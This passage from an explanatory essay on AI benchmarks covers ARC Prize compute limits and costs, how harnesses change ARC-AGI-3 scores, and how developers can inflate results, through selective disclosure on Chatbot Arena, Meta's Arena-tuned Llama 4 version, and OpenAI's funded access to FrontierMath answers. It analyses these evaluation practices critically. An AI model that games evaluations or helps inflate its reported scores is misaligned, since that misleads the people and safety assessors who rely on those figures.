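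The rerun may understate how much the hardware limit affected the contest, because it changed the hardware after the teams had already chosen models to suit the old hardware. A team that expected five hours on four L4s had to pick a small model. A faster computer lets that model make more attempts at each problem, but it doesn't make the model better at mathematics. If the organisers had announced the better hardware a year earlier, the teams could have built their entries around much larger models.

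The rerun therefore measured only the direct effect of the limit, which was small. The indirect effect, through entrants' choice of model, could have been much larger. o3-preview's score gives only a loose idea of its size, because that model differed from the entries in training as well as compute, and entrants could not have downloaded it whatever hardware they had. In Nitarach's AIMO 3 tests, a larger model helped far more than any change of prompt, which also suggests that the choice of model matters most.

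### What extra spending buys

o3-preview had already shown how expensive a high score could be. On 20 December 2024, ARC Prize published its results on the original ARC puzzles at two levels of computing. At the lower level, the model solved 75.7% of the semi-private puzzles at a cost of about $20 each. At the higher level, it used 172 times as much computing and solved 87.5%. At the same rate, that would be about $3,400 per puzzle, and ARC Prize later raised its cost estimates roughly tenfold. That year's best contest entry, at 53.5%, ran on hardware worth a tiny fraction of this.

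An average price hides how quickly the returns diminished. If a system scores s₁ at a cost of c₁ per task and s₂ at a higher cost c₂, then

cost of each additional solved task = (c₂ − c₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

Using the original estimate, raising o3-preview's score from 75.7% to 87.5% increased the cost per puzzle attempted from $20 to $3,440. That is (3,440 − 20)/(0.875 − 0.757), or about $29,000 for each extra puzzle solved. The higher score showed that the model could solve many of the remaining puzzles if it had enough time, which was useful to know even though nobody would pay that much for the answer to a coloured-grid puzzle.

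On ARC-AGI-2, the same calculation gives a cost of about $131 for each extra puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with Poetiq's harness. Chollet and colleagues note that, by Poetiq's account, the harness had similar accuracy with Claude Opus 4.5 but cost about $60 per puzzle. The table compares several systems, and its last column divides each system's cost per puzzle by its score.

| System on ARC-AGI-2 | Score | Cost per puzzle | Cost per solved puzzle |
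|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 contest winner | 24.03% | $0.20 | $0.83 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 | $2.61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with Poetiq's harness | 54% | $31 | $57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.9% | $1.90 | $3.59 |
| 2026 contest winner | 91.25% | about $0.21 | $0.23 |

The GPT-5.2 figures come from *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The contest scores are for the private puzzles and the commercial scores are for the semi-private puzzles. ARC Prize designed the two sets to be equally hard. The costs are less comparable, because a commercial price may include the developer's profit and part of the cost of training the model, while the contest figure covers only the hardware for the final run. This makes the contest winners look somewhat cheaper than they were.

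Even so, the price of a given score fell very quickly. Poetiq's result cost $31 per puzzle, and GPT-5.2 came out within weeks and nearly matched it for about a sixteenth of that. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.2 with Poetiq's harness then reached 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each. A year later, a contest entry scored far higher than any of these for about 21 cents per puzzle. The $31 result therefore showed early what systems would soon do for much less money.

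People are also expensive by this standard. ARC Prize paid its human testers $5 per puzzle, plus $115 to $150 for attending. The LessWrong post estimates from ARC Prize's data that the average tester solved at most about 53% of the semi-private puzzles. To reach the contest's 85% target, entrants therefore had to score well above typical human accuracy at less than a tenth of the human price.

Case and Danger built a solver that uses no neural network. It searches for a short program that reproduces the example grids. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each, more than 5,000 times cheaper than the 2025 winner. It finished all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, which left time to run the 2025 winner's program too, and the two together scored 31.53% on Kaggle.

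It is unclear how much the symbolic solver added to that score. When Nguyen and Trinh ran the 2025 winners' released model several times on its own, it averaged 28.96%, and scores for identical configurations had a standard deviation of 1.94 points. The single score of 31.53% for the model and solver combined is about 1.3 standard deviations higher, so chance could account for the difference.

### Fitting a large model into 96 GB

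Contest teams improved their scores partly by getting much larger models to run on the same hardware. Frieder used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, and puts its size at 176 billion parameters. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it would need 352 GB of memory, but four L4 GPUs have 96 GB in total. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model and give its size as 125 billion parameters, which would still need 250 GB.

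The model is a mixture of experts. Each layer contains 512 small networks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. Only about 6 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs relatively little calculation for its size. But the router might send text to any of the experts, so they all have to be in memory, which made memory a tighter limit than speed.

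Frieder's system combines several ways around this:

- Pruning removes the experts that matter least.
- Quantisation stores each parameter of the remaining experts in three bits instead of sixteen. At three bits throughout, even 176 billion parameters would take up only 66 GB.
- Distillation trains the compressed model to imitate the original, which recovers some of the accuracy lost in rounding.
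- The software moves part of the model's record of earlier text from the graphics processors to the computer's ordinary memory.
- A small, fast model guesses the next few words, and the large model checks them together instead of producing each one separately.

The saved memory is useful because a reasoning model needs a lot of room for its notes. Frieder's system runs several AI agents at once. Each writes a program to solve a puzzle, tests it in its own workspace and revises it. Another agent then inspects the results. The ARC-AGI-3 version fits on a single RTX PRO 6000, which also has 96 GB of memory.

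Nguyen and Trinh found that pruning experts let the processors hold more working text. Capacity across all the puzzles in progress rose from about 550,000 tokens with all 512 experts in each layer to 1.39 million with 384 experts, and to 1.96 million with 296 experts and a more compact index. Accuracy fell when the researchers chose which experts to keep solely by how often the model used them on ARC puzzles. Their best system scored 56.67% on the semi-private puzzles.

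With a smaller model, the score depended heavily on how the time was used. On four L4s, Qwen3.8-27B generates about 490 tokens per second, or 21 million over twelve hours. That is about 62,000 tokens for each test grid, enough for one long attempt at every grid but not two. Nguyen and Trinh made sure every grid got its first long attempt before any got a second, stopped attempts that ran too long, and had the model write a program to check its answer against the examples. With these changes and some extra training, the score rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. They attribute most of the gain to how they ran the model and less to the training.

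ARC Prize had tested the original version of that model without the contest's time limit, and it scored 42.36% at about 45 cents per puzzle. The tuned version did at least as well for less than half the cost. So a compute-limited score can match or beat an unrestricted score for the same model, because contest teams put more work into running it well.

### The results of ARC Prize 2026

The results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026 were far better than the previous year's. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the ARC-AGI-2 track with 91.25% on the private puzzles. Tufa Labs came second, and four teams passed the 85% target. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, and Chen came second.

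The two Kaggle contests attracted 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries. ARC Prize awarded nearly $1 million, of which Chen received about $450,000 for scores and papers. The $700,000 Grand Prize for ARC-AGI-3 went unclaimed.

EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Chen also won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The prize's name can be misleading because its criteria had changed since 2025, when up to five teams that reached 85% would have shared $700,000. Under the 2026 rules in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the Grand Prize was $275,000 for the best written account of a solution. A separate $150,000 bonus was for the first eligible solution to reach 85%, but all four teams that did so shared it.

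The hardware for ARC-AGI-2 was the same in both years, so faster processors cannot explain the rise from 24% to 91%. The other possible causes are better models, better software and another year of practice with the format. Nguyen and Trinh's experiments give a rough idea of how the first two contributed. They further trained the 2025 winners' model and improved how it shared the four processors, but it averaged only 33.06%. Replacing it with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next took their best score to 56.67%. Frieder started from the same model on the same hardware and reached 87.22% on the public leaderboard.

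New open-weight models were therefore probably necessary for the 2026 scores, but they were not enough. Two systems built on the same model scored about 30 points apart. Each score is the best of several runs, but luck is very unlikely to produce a gap that large. Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result, and a comparison of two finished systems cannot show which differences mattered most.

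Very small models improved too. One with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. It would have comfortably beaten the 2025 winner, although it is probably more than a thousand times smaller than the model Frieder used.

The ARC-AGI-3 contest results were closer to those of commercial models. On the foundation's standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2%, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 49.8%. The contest winner scored 72.56%. Its developers had the advantage of being able to design their software for these games, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% with a harness adapted to that model. The contest also used a different set of hidden games from the one used for commercial models.

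ARC Prize spent $26,000, or about $470 per game, to test the earlier GPT-6 Astra on the 55 semi-private games, and the model scored 62.7%. The contest allowed only nine hours on one RTX PRO 6000, which would cost $45 even at $5 an hour, a generous estimate of the rent.

Tufa Labs had already done well at the contest's first milestone, in June, with Qwen 3.6 27B, a model small enough to run on one processor. According to ARC Prize, the team deliberately kept its harness simple and found that hand-made tools reduced the score. The team attributed its gains to better base models and to letting the model see images as well as text. This fits the AIMO results, where a better model also helped more than anything built around it, but it is harder to reconcile with the gap between the two Qwen3.8-Flash-Next systems. Elaborate software may have helped more on ARC-AGI-2.

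### How far behind were the offline entries?

The 85% target makes it possible to estimate how long a capability takes to spread from the leading developers to anyone with a few processors. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles on 12 February 2026. This is fractionally below the target, but the difference is less than one puzzle. Contest submissions closed on 2 November, and ARC Prize announced the results on 4 December. This gives

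12 February to 2 November = 263 days, or about 8.6 months.

Counting to the announcement instead gives 295 days, or about 9.7 months. The submission deadline is a better endpoint because the winning programs already existed by then. At least one may have passed 85% weeks or months earlier, so 8.6 months is best read as an upper limit on the delay.

The estimate is uncertain for three reasons. With 120 puzzles, a score of 85% has a standard error of about 3.3 points, so a system could pass the target a little early or late by luck. The two scores also come from different hidden sets. Finally, the contest only opened on 25 March, so the delay partly reflects when teams had a reason to try.

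The delay seems to have been even shorter on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on 3 September, and a contest entry that would score 72.56% existed by 2 November, 60 days later. That delay applies only to the model's score in the standard harness. GPT-6 Astra had scored about 37 points higher in a harness that preserved its reasoning, and no offline contest entry came close to that.

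A delay on one benchmark also doesn't measure how far open models lag in general. ARC has public examples, a cash prize and thousands of people trying to solve it, all of which should shorten the delay. Teams could also generate as many practice puzzles as they liked and check the answers automatically. Open models might take much longer to catch up on a skill without these advantages, such as judging whether a research idea is promising.

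### Cost and spread, but not the upper limit

A compute-limited score is good evidence of how cheaply a program can do a task. The 2026 results show that 21 cents of computing is enough to solve a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, regardless of what commercial developers charge. The winning programs run offline, on processors that anyone can rent or buy, so no company can withdraw the capability by changing its prices or closing an account.

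Keeping the same limits from year to year also ensures that scores don't rise just because contestants have more computing. ARC Prize did this on ARC-AGI-2, providing four L4s in both 2025 and 2026. It had doubled the computing between 2024 and 2025, but it also changed the puzzles, so those scores were not comparable anyway.

Contest scores achieved under a compute limit understate what frontier models can do, by an amount that varies. The gap was 30 points on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. A year later, on ARC-AGI-3, it was about nine points with the standard harness and more than 27 with an adapted one. Because the gap varies this much, nobody can estimate the models' full capability by adding a fixed correction to the contest score.

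Treating an ARC solver that uses little compute as an efficient general reasoner is also risky. Case and Danger's program solves one puzzle in eight with almost no compute, but it relies on pattern detectors that they designed for this kind of puzzle. Frieder's system is based on a general language model, but pruning and retraining it for one contest could have damaged its other abilities. Running a few standard tests of coding, mathematics and general knowledge before and after compression would show how much of the original model's ability remains.

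Organisers could learn more about the upper limit by rerunning the best entries with more compute, as AIMO did. Giving each of the top five ARC-AGI-2 entries ten times the usual allowance would cost about $2,500. These entries would still have been designed for the usual allowance, so it would be better to let the winners submit a second version designed for the larger one. Organisers could then publish each team's score at both allowances to show how much the contest's limit had lowered the scores.

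## Why can one model score 70% and 100% on the same test?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's standard harness and 100% in one adapted to OpenAI's models. The main difference between the harnesses was how much of its earlier thinking the model could still read while it played.

### What a model remembers between moves

A language model has no memory of its own between requests, so each time the harness requests a move, it has to send whatever information the model should have about the game so far. A reasoning model produces a long stretch of private reasoning, then a short reply containing the move.

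ARC Prize's standard harness keeps the model's replies from earlier turns but drops its reasoning. According to the prompt printed in *ARC-AGI-3*, the model's whole reply would carry over to the next turn. The model could therefore leave itself notes in the reply, but it lost anything it had worked out and not written down. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Each grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the history had room for only about 42 grids. This is a bit like a game in which a new player takes over after every move, with only the previous players' notes and a record of recent moves.

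A provider adapter adds two features that the model's developer designed. Retained reasoning sends the model's private reasoning back to it with each new request. Compaction summarises a history that has grown too long, so the model continues from the summary instead of losing the oldest part altogether.

### From under 1% to 38%

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize later studied 160 replays of two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. It attributed the low scores to three errors, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes. The models noticed what single moves did without working out the rules, mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, and treated a lucky win as proof of a false theory. In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level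 believing that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching and pushing shapes, and the model never recovered on the second level. The Decoder expected the analysis to encourage critics who think language models only match patterns.

In July, OpenAI offered a different explanation for its models' low scores. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%, although it had solved an open problem in mathematics and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's researchers looked at its attempts and saw that it was working out each game from scratch at every move. When they turned on retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. They estimated that the average human tester scored 48%.

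Forgetting might explain why GPT-5.5 kept switching between theories. It is a less convincing explanation for Opus 4.7, which held on to false theories for too long. Better memory could even have made Opus 4.7 hold on to them longer. Rerunning both models with their reasoning retained would help separate the two explanations.

Press coverage compared Sol's 38.3% with its official 7.8% and with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just achieved. Those two scores come from the semi-private games, so neither comparison is fair. It is also unclear whether the public or hidden games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the hidden games as much harder, while ARC Prize's later testing policy describes the public games as harder. In the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the earlier description.

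### GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses

ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in both harnesses in September, at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how long the model thinks. These are ARC Prize's results for the four highest levels on the 55 semi-private games, with costs to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
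| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

More reasoning made the runs cheaper because the model needed fewer moves and therefore fewer requests. In the standard harness, raising reasoning effort from medium to max also raised the score by 24 points. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. According to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article on the technology news site TNW, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The model should have had little private reasoning to retain at that setting, so compaction or some other difference between the harnesses probably explains much of the gain there.

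The small differences in the adapter column mean very little. ARC Prize runs each test once, and one of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points, more than the gap between the highest and lowest of the four scores. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed Astra's score from 98.6% in its draft announcement to 99.99% in the published version. ARC Prize's table has 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run.

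Many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, made a more serious mistake by comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra had the adapter and Sol did not. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, still an eightfold increase in two months.

However, TNW's headline goes too far in the other direction. The harness had a large effect, but changing the model raised scores more. Moving from Sol to Astra added about 55 points in the standard harness and about 62 with retained reasoning and compaction, although Sol's score in the second comparison comes from the public games. Changing the harness added 25 points for Sol and 37 for Astra.

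### The ranking changes too

Other companies' models show gaps of different sizes. The standard scores below are those given earlier, and the higher scores for the three newer models come from ARC Prize's *Results*:

| Model | Standard harness | Higher score | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 17 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 30 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37 |
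| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 48 |

Sources disagree on Fable 5.2's standard score. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gave it as 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). ARC Prize's *Results* doesn't resolve the disagreement because it lists only one score for the model, 97.72%, which is presumably the adapter score. The two standard scores differ by only slightly more than one game is worth, and Fable 5.2 ranks first in the standard harness with either.

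With the higher scores, GPT-6.2 Astra moves ahead of Fable 5.2, and Gemini 4 Argon, which was about 31 points behind Fable 5.2, nearly matches it. The adapter scores are so close to 100% that they barely separate the leading models. The standard harness still separates them, but its scores partly reflect how well each model writes notes to itself.

*Results* also gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model. It lists the standard score for GPT-5.6 and the adapter score for GPT-6, so anyone who compares the two could easily repeat the mistake in the launch coverage.

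### The case for a common harness

If each developer supplied its own software, a test meant for unprepared models would partly measure how much work the developer's engineers had put in. People can finish the games at ARC Prize's testing centre without a briefing or special tools, and the foundation thinks a generally intelligent AI should be able to do the same.

The foundation also had some evidence that purpose-built harnesses do not generalise reliably. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses using three of the public games, then tried them on the rest of the public set. On a version of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one. On another game, it scored 0% both ways. *ARC-AGI-3* draws the stronger conclusion that success on games the designers have seen does not carry over to new ones. But the 97.1% score looks like a case of successful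 transfer, because that game was not one of the three the researchers had worked with.

They also showed that Opus 4.6 could read the grids and send moves correctly, so its 0% without the harness had another cause, possibly poor strategy, poor memory or both.

Later harnesses scored much higher, but on weaker tests. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens, and use it to plan. The team got 99% by running Claude Opus 4.8 first, using the stronger Fable 5 to replay any game that scored below 80, and keeping the better score. The games were public and the harness was designed for ARC-AGI-3, so the result is weak evidence of how well the models would cope with something new.

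ARC Prize sees some value in harness research and expects the most general ideas to be built into the models themselves. This happened with chain-of-thought prompting, which has a model write out its steps before answering. Outsiders first added it to GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into o1. On this view, testing models with the same harness shows how far they have absorbed such ideas.

### The case for adapters

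OpenAI replies that the standard harness tests its models under conditions its customers rarely encounter. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning during a task, and ChatGPT and Codex run them that way. A company deciding whether to use GPT-6.2 Astra for long tasks would learn more from a test with the same features turned on.

A common harness can also favor some models over others. Taking away the private reasoning lowers a model's score only a little if it puts its plans in its replies, but a lot if it does not. The gaps of 17 to 48 points suggest that the same restriction affected the models very differently. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a further dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Anthropic's interface already offered.

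The standard test may also lower scores by stopping a model that takes more than five times the human number of moves on a level, a limit ARC Prize sets to save money. ARC Prize calls the effect negligible because finishing a level that slowly earns at most (1/5)², or 4%. But a stopped model also misses the later levels, which count for more, so a model that learns slowly and then plays well could lose much more than 4%.

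François Chollet, ARC Prize's co-founder, accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allowed general features that any customer could use and that the developer had not built for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this acceptable "as long as the settings and the cost are clearly reported." After the Astra tests, ARC Prize decided to report both kinds of score.

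This is a sensible dividing line, though it will sometimes be hard to apply. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes a run of Claude Opus 5 with an open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The official score for Opus 5 was 30.16%. The toolkit is general and anyone can use it, but it comes from a third party, so it is neither ARC Prize's standard harness nor the model developer's adapter. Strands Agents also presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize keeps the others private, so the two scores are not directly comparable.

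### Which score should a safety assessor use?

The standard score measures how well a model does with the same minimal help as the others, so it is better for comparing models or following progress from one to the next. The adapter score measures what a customer can get from the model with its developer's own features. Neither score shows that a model is generally intelligent. ARC Prize declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI even at 99.9%, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world.

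A safety assessor usually has a different question, which is the most that anyone could get the model to do. If s(M, H) is the score of model M in harness H, then

upper limit for M = the largest value of s(M, H), over all harnesses H that do not contain the answers.

The last condition excludes tricks such as replaying human moves. Apart from luck, every score from an allowed harness is at or below the upper limit, so the highest score is the closest estimate of that limit. A low score in one harness shows only that the model failed with that software.

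An assessor who overestimates a model may impose unnecessary safeguards, but one who underestimates it may approve the release of something dangerous. Suppose a model can break into a computer network only if it remembers what it tried over several hundred steps. A test that discards the model's reasoning could make it look harmless, even though an attacker could turn on retained reasoning through the developer's ordinary interface.

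Even the adapter score may be too low for this purpose. Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, but Zeng and colleagues report that the same model scored 95.35% on those games with their purpose-built harness. The human ingenuity in that harness is a reason to discount the score as a measure of the model's general intelligence. A safety assessor has much less reason to ignore the score, since people who want to misuse a model can be ingenious too. An assessor could pay a skilled team to build the best harness it can on practice tasks, then test that harness on hidden ones.

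## What happens when entrants choose what to reveal, or help pay for the test?

A developer that tests 27 equally good versions of a model and publishes only the best score will, on average, publish a figure about two standard deviations above the true level. This practice is called selective disclosure. Luck inflates the top score in a prize contest in the same way, but everyone can see how many teams entered. Readers of a company's announcement usually can't tell whether the company had other scores.

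Let N be the number of versions and σ the standard deviation of the random error in each score. If the errors follow a normal curve and the versions are equally good, then

average published score = true level + c_N × σ,

where c_N is the average value of the largest of N draws from a standard normal curve.

On Chatbot Arena, σ depends on the number of votes. Between two well-matched models, one rating point changes the chance of winning a vote by about 0.144 percentage points. A model's share of 2,000 votes has a standard error of about 1.12 percentage points, so σ is 1.12/0.144, or about 7.8 rating points.

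| Versions tested | c_N | Average inflation with 2,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 7 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 12 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 16 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 17 points |

In practice the versions differ in quality, so the developer's choice is partly luck and partly a real improvement. If their true levels have a standard deviation of τ, then on average

luck in the best score = c_N × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

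real improvement = c_N × τ² / √(σ² + τ²).

When σ and τ are equal, half of the apparent gain is real.

### Chatbot Arena and the 27 versions from Meta

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, accused Chatbot Arena of letting a few large companies do this. They combined records of 2 million battles, the site's name for head-to-head votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 battles from the live site in early 2025 to identify the companies behind unreleased models. Meta had 27 such models on the main site shortly before it released Llama 4, and 16 more on the site's image leaderboard. Google had ten on the main site, and academic labs had none. Companies did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped.

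The researchers could not see those scores, so they don't know how much Meta gained. Instead, they entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The researchers acknowledged that many of them worked at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes on the leaderboard.

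Singh and colleagues also complained that some developers received much more data than others. Each battle shows the developers what a visitor asked, and the questions are useful for training. They estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. One reason is that the site showed some companies' models much more often. At the peak, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of a day's battles, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka. Old questions also help a developer prepare for new ones, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 were repeated word for word in January.

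To estimate how much the data helped, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on mixes containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. The share of comparisons won against Meta's Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the three copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. Arena data therefore made the models much better at Arena-style questions but didn't improve their general knowledge. The gain is still useful, because MMLU doesn't measure how well a model answers the questions people ask.

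### The Arena team's reply

LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that Cohere itself had tested nine that year. It also objected that ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge, is not the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's, but that correlation might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena questions.

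Some of the disagreement was about definitions. LMArena put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the parameters, and 29.7% for open-weight ones. Together these make 38.6%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

The more important dispute was over the size of the advantage. LMArena calculated that choosing the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds about 11 points, and that this gain shrinks to nothing as new votes come in. The formula above gives about 14 points, so LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck is reasonable. The paper's simulation suggested much larger gains, although the paper gives inconsistent figures of about 100 points for 10 versions and about 50 points for 20. LMArena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

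Even the smaller figure, a gain of 50 points from testing 20 versions, requires a spread of about 27 points in the versions' scores. With 2,000 votes per version, luck would account for only about 4 of the 50 points. The other 46 would be a real advantage at winning votes, which collecting new votes would not remove. LMArena considers this a benefit because it helps a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the developer has found only the version that best suits the Arena's visitors.

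LMArena also pointed out that the scores of the two identical Aya models were within each other's margins of error. They differed by 17 points, and two scores with that much error differ by about 12 points on average. But a company that can discard the lower score can use this ordinary noise to get a higher published score.

LMArena announced that it would mark retired models clearly and state that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, the winner's score would be "provisional" until it had received 2,000 votes after release. If the earlier votes still count, those 2,000 votes would only halve the part of the score due to luck, from about 16 points to 8 for the best of 27 models. Counting only the votes cast after release would remove that part.

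These changes did not include the researchers' main proposal, to publish every tested version's score permanently. The software developer Simon Willison thought LMArena had missed the most interesting point. He argued that hiding the rejected versions encourages companies to game the ranking and conceals how well they are doing at building useful models. The leaderboard shows the same score for a company whose 27 attempts range from poor to excellent as for one whose first attempt was excellent.

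### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in 2025, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that earned it a high place on Chatbot Arena was not the version that the public could download. According to Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data to AI developers, Meta had tuned the Arena version to win votes. When asked what time it was, that version produced bullet points, bold text and emojis but didn't answer.

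LMArena later defended its policy by saying that it published only the score of the model a company released. The Maverick case showed that this defense depends on the company entering the same model it releases. Singh and colleagues note that nothing guarantees that the leaderboard version matches the one available through a company's public interface. LMArena could check by buying access as an ordinary customer and running the public version alongside the submitted one.

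### Who paid for FrontierMath?

A company that helps pay for a test may also get to see the answers. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The following month, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved just over 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for other models. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and that Epoch AI did not disclose this until the day of the o3 announcement. An Epoch AI contractor then complained online that mathematicians who wrote problems had not known about OpenAI's role.

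According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50, for which it would receive only the problems. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions and answers with anyone else.

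Epoch AI also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November launch but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement. The contract did not stop it from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but many of them did not know. Its associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and wrote, in a reply to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that drew attention to the arrangement, that openness with contributors should have been a "non-negotiable part" of the agreement. Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they took part.

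There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems. Besiroglu said the two organisations had a verbal agreement against it, and OpenAI staff said they had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development, but outsiders had to take their word for this. A company that promises not to train on the problems can also still use them to choose between versions of a model, which can inflate its score.

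The holdout set could not show at the time whether access had helped OpenAI's score, because Epoch AI was still finishing the set in January 2025, after OpenAI had announced the score. It would also have been a fairly weak check. If a model scores about 25%, the difference between its results on 250 known problems and 50 held-out ones has a standard error of about 6.7 points, so only a gap of more than about 13 points would be clear evidence that access had helped. OpenAI also had the text of the holdout problems, so it could in principle have hired mathematicians to solve them.

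Such scores are hard to interpret. OpenAI later reported that its smaller o3-mini model solved over 32% of FrontierMath with access to the programming language Python. The same model scored 11% in Epoch AI's own test, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness, more computing power or a different selection of problems, but said it did not fully know OpenAI's methods. Any of these could explain the gap without cheating, since a change of harness alone changed GPT-6 Astra's score by more.

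### Taking the money without sharing the answers

AIMO's organisers tested o3-preview on a machine set up to stop the problems from leaking to OpenAI. The model's score of at least 43 out of 50 therefore raises fewer doubts about OpenAI's access to the problems than the 25% on FrontierMath, although OpenAI still chose which model to submit.

ARC Prize also takes money from the companies it tests. Five AI labs helped fund ARC-AGI-3 when the foundation launched its verification programme, ARC Prize Verified. Its rules try to separate the money from the results:

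- Donors get no access to unpublished tasks and cannot delay a result.
- Companies must agree not to keep any data from the tests.
- Staff and board members with an interest in a lab take no part in decisions about it.
- Outside academics review the methods, though not every individual result.
- The foundation can remove a cheating company's scores and ban it permanently.

These are much better safeguards than a verbal agreement, but they still allow selective disclosure. ARC Prize publishes an unreleased model's result no later than 30 days after the model's public release, so no deadline applies if the company never releases the model. A developer could therefore have several unreleased models tested and release only the one that did best. The foundation says its tests are "not a development tool", which should discourage this, but its policy doesn't limit the number of tests per company.

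The foundation's practice is also looser than its written rules in at least one respect. Its policy caps a test run at $10,000, yet the GPT-6 Astra runs at the four highest effort levels all cost well over that. The foundation evidently makes exceptions for important models. That is reasonable, but publishing a rule for these exceptions would help show that donors do not get special treatment.

Another rule may be too strict. When an outside team submits its own system for verification on ARC-AGI-2, the system's public and semi-private scores must be within three points of each other. For a system that solves half the tasks, the difference between its scores on two random sets of 120 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. Such a system would fail the check nearly two-thirds of the time, even if the team had been honest. Matching the two sets for difficulty helps, but probably not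 enough to make three points a sensible limit.

### Two gold medals in 2025

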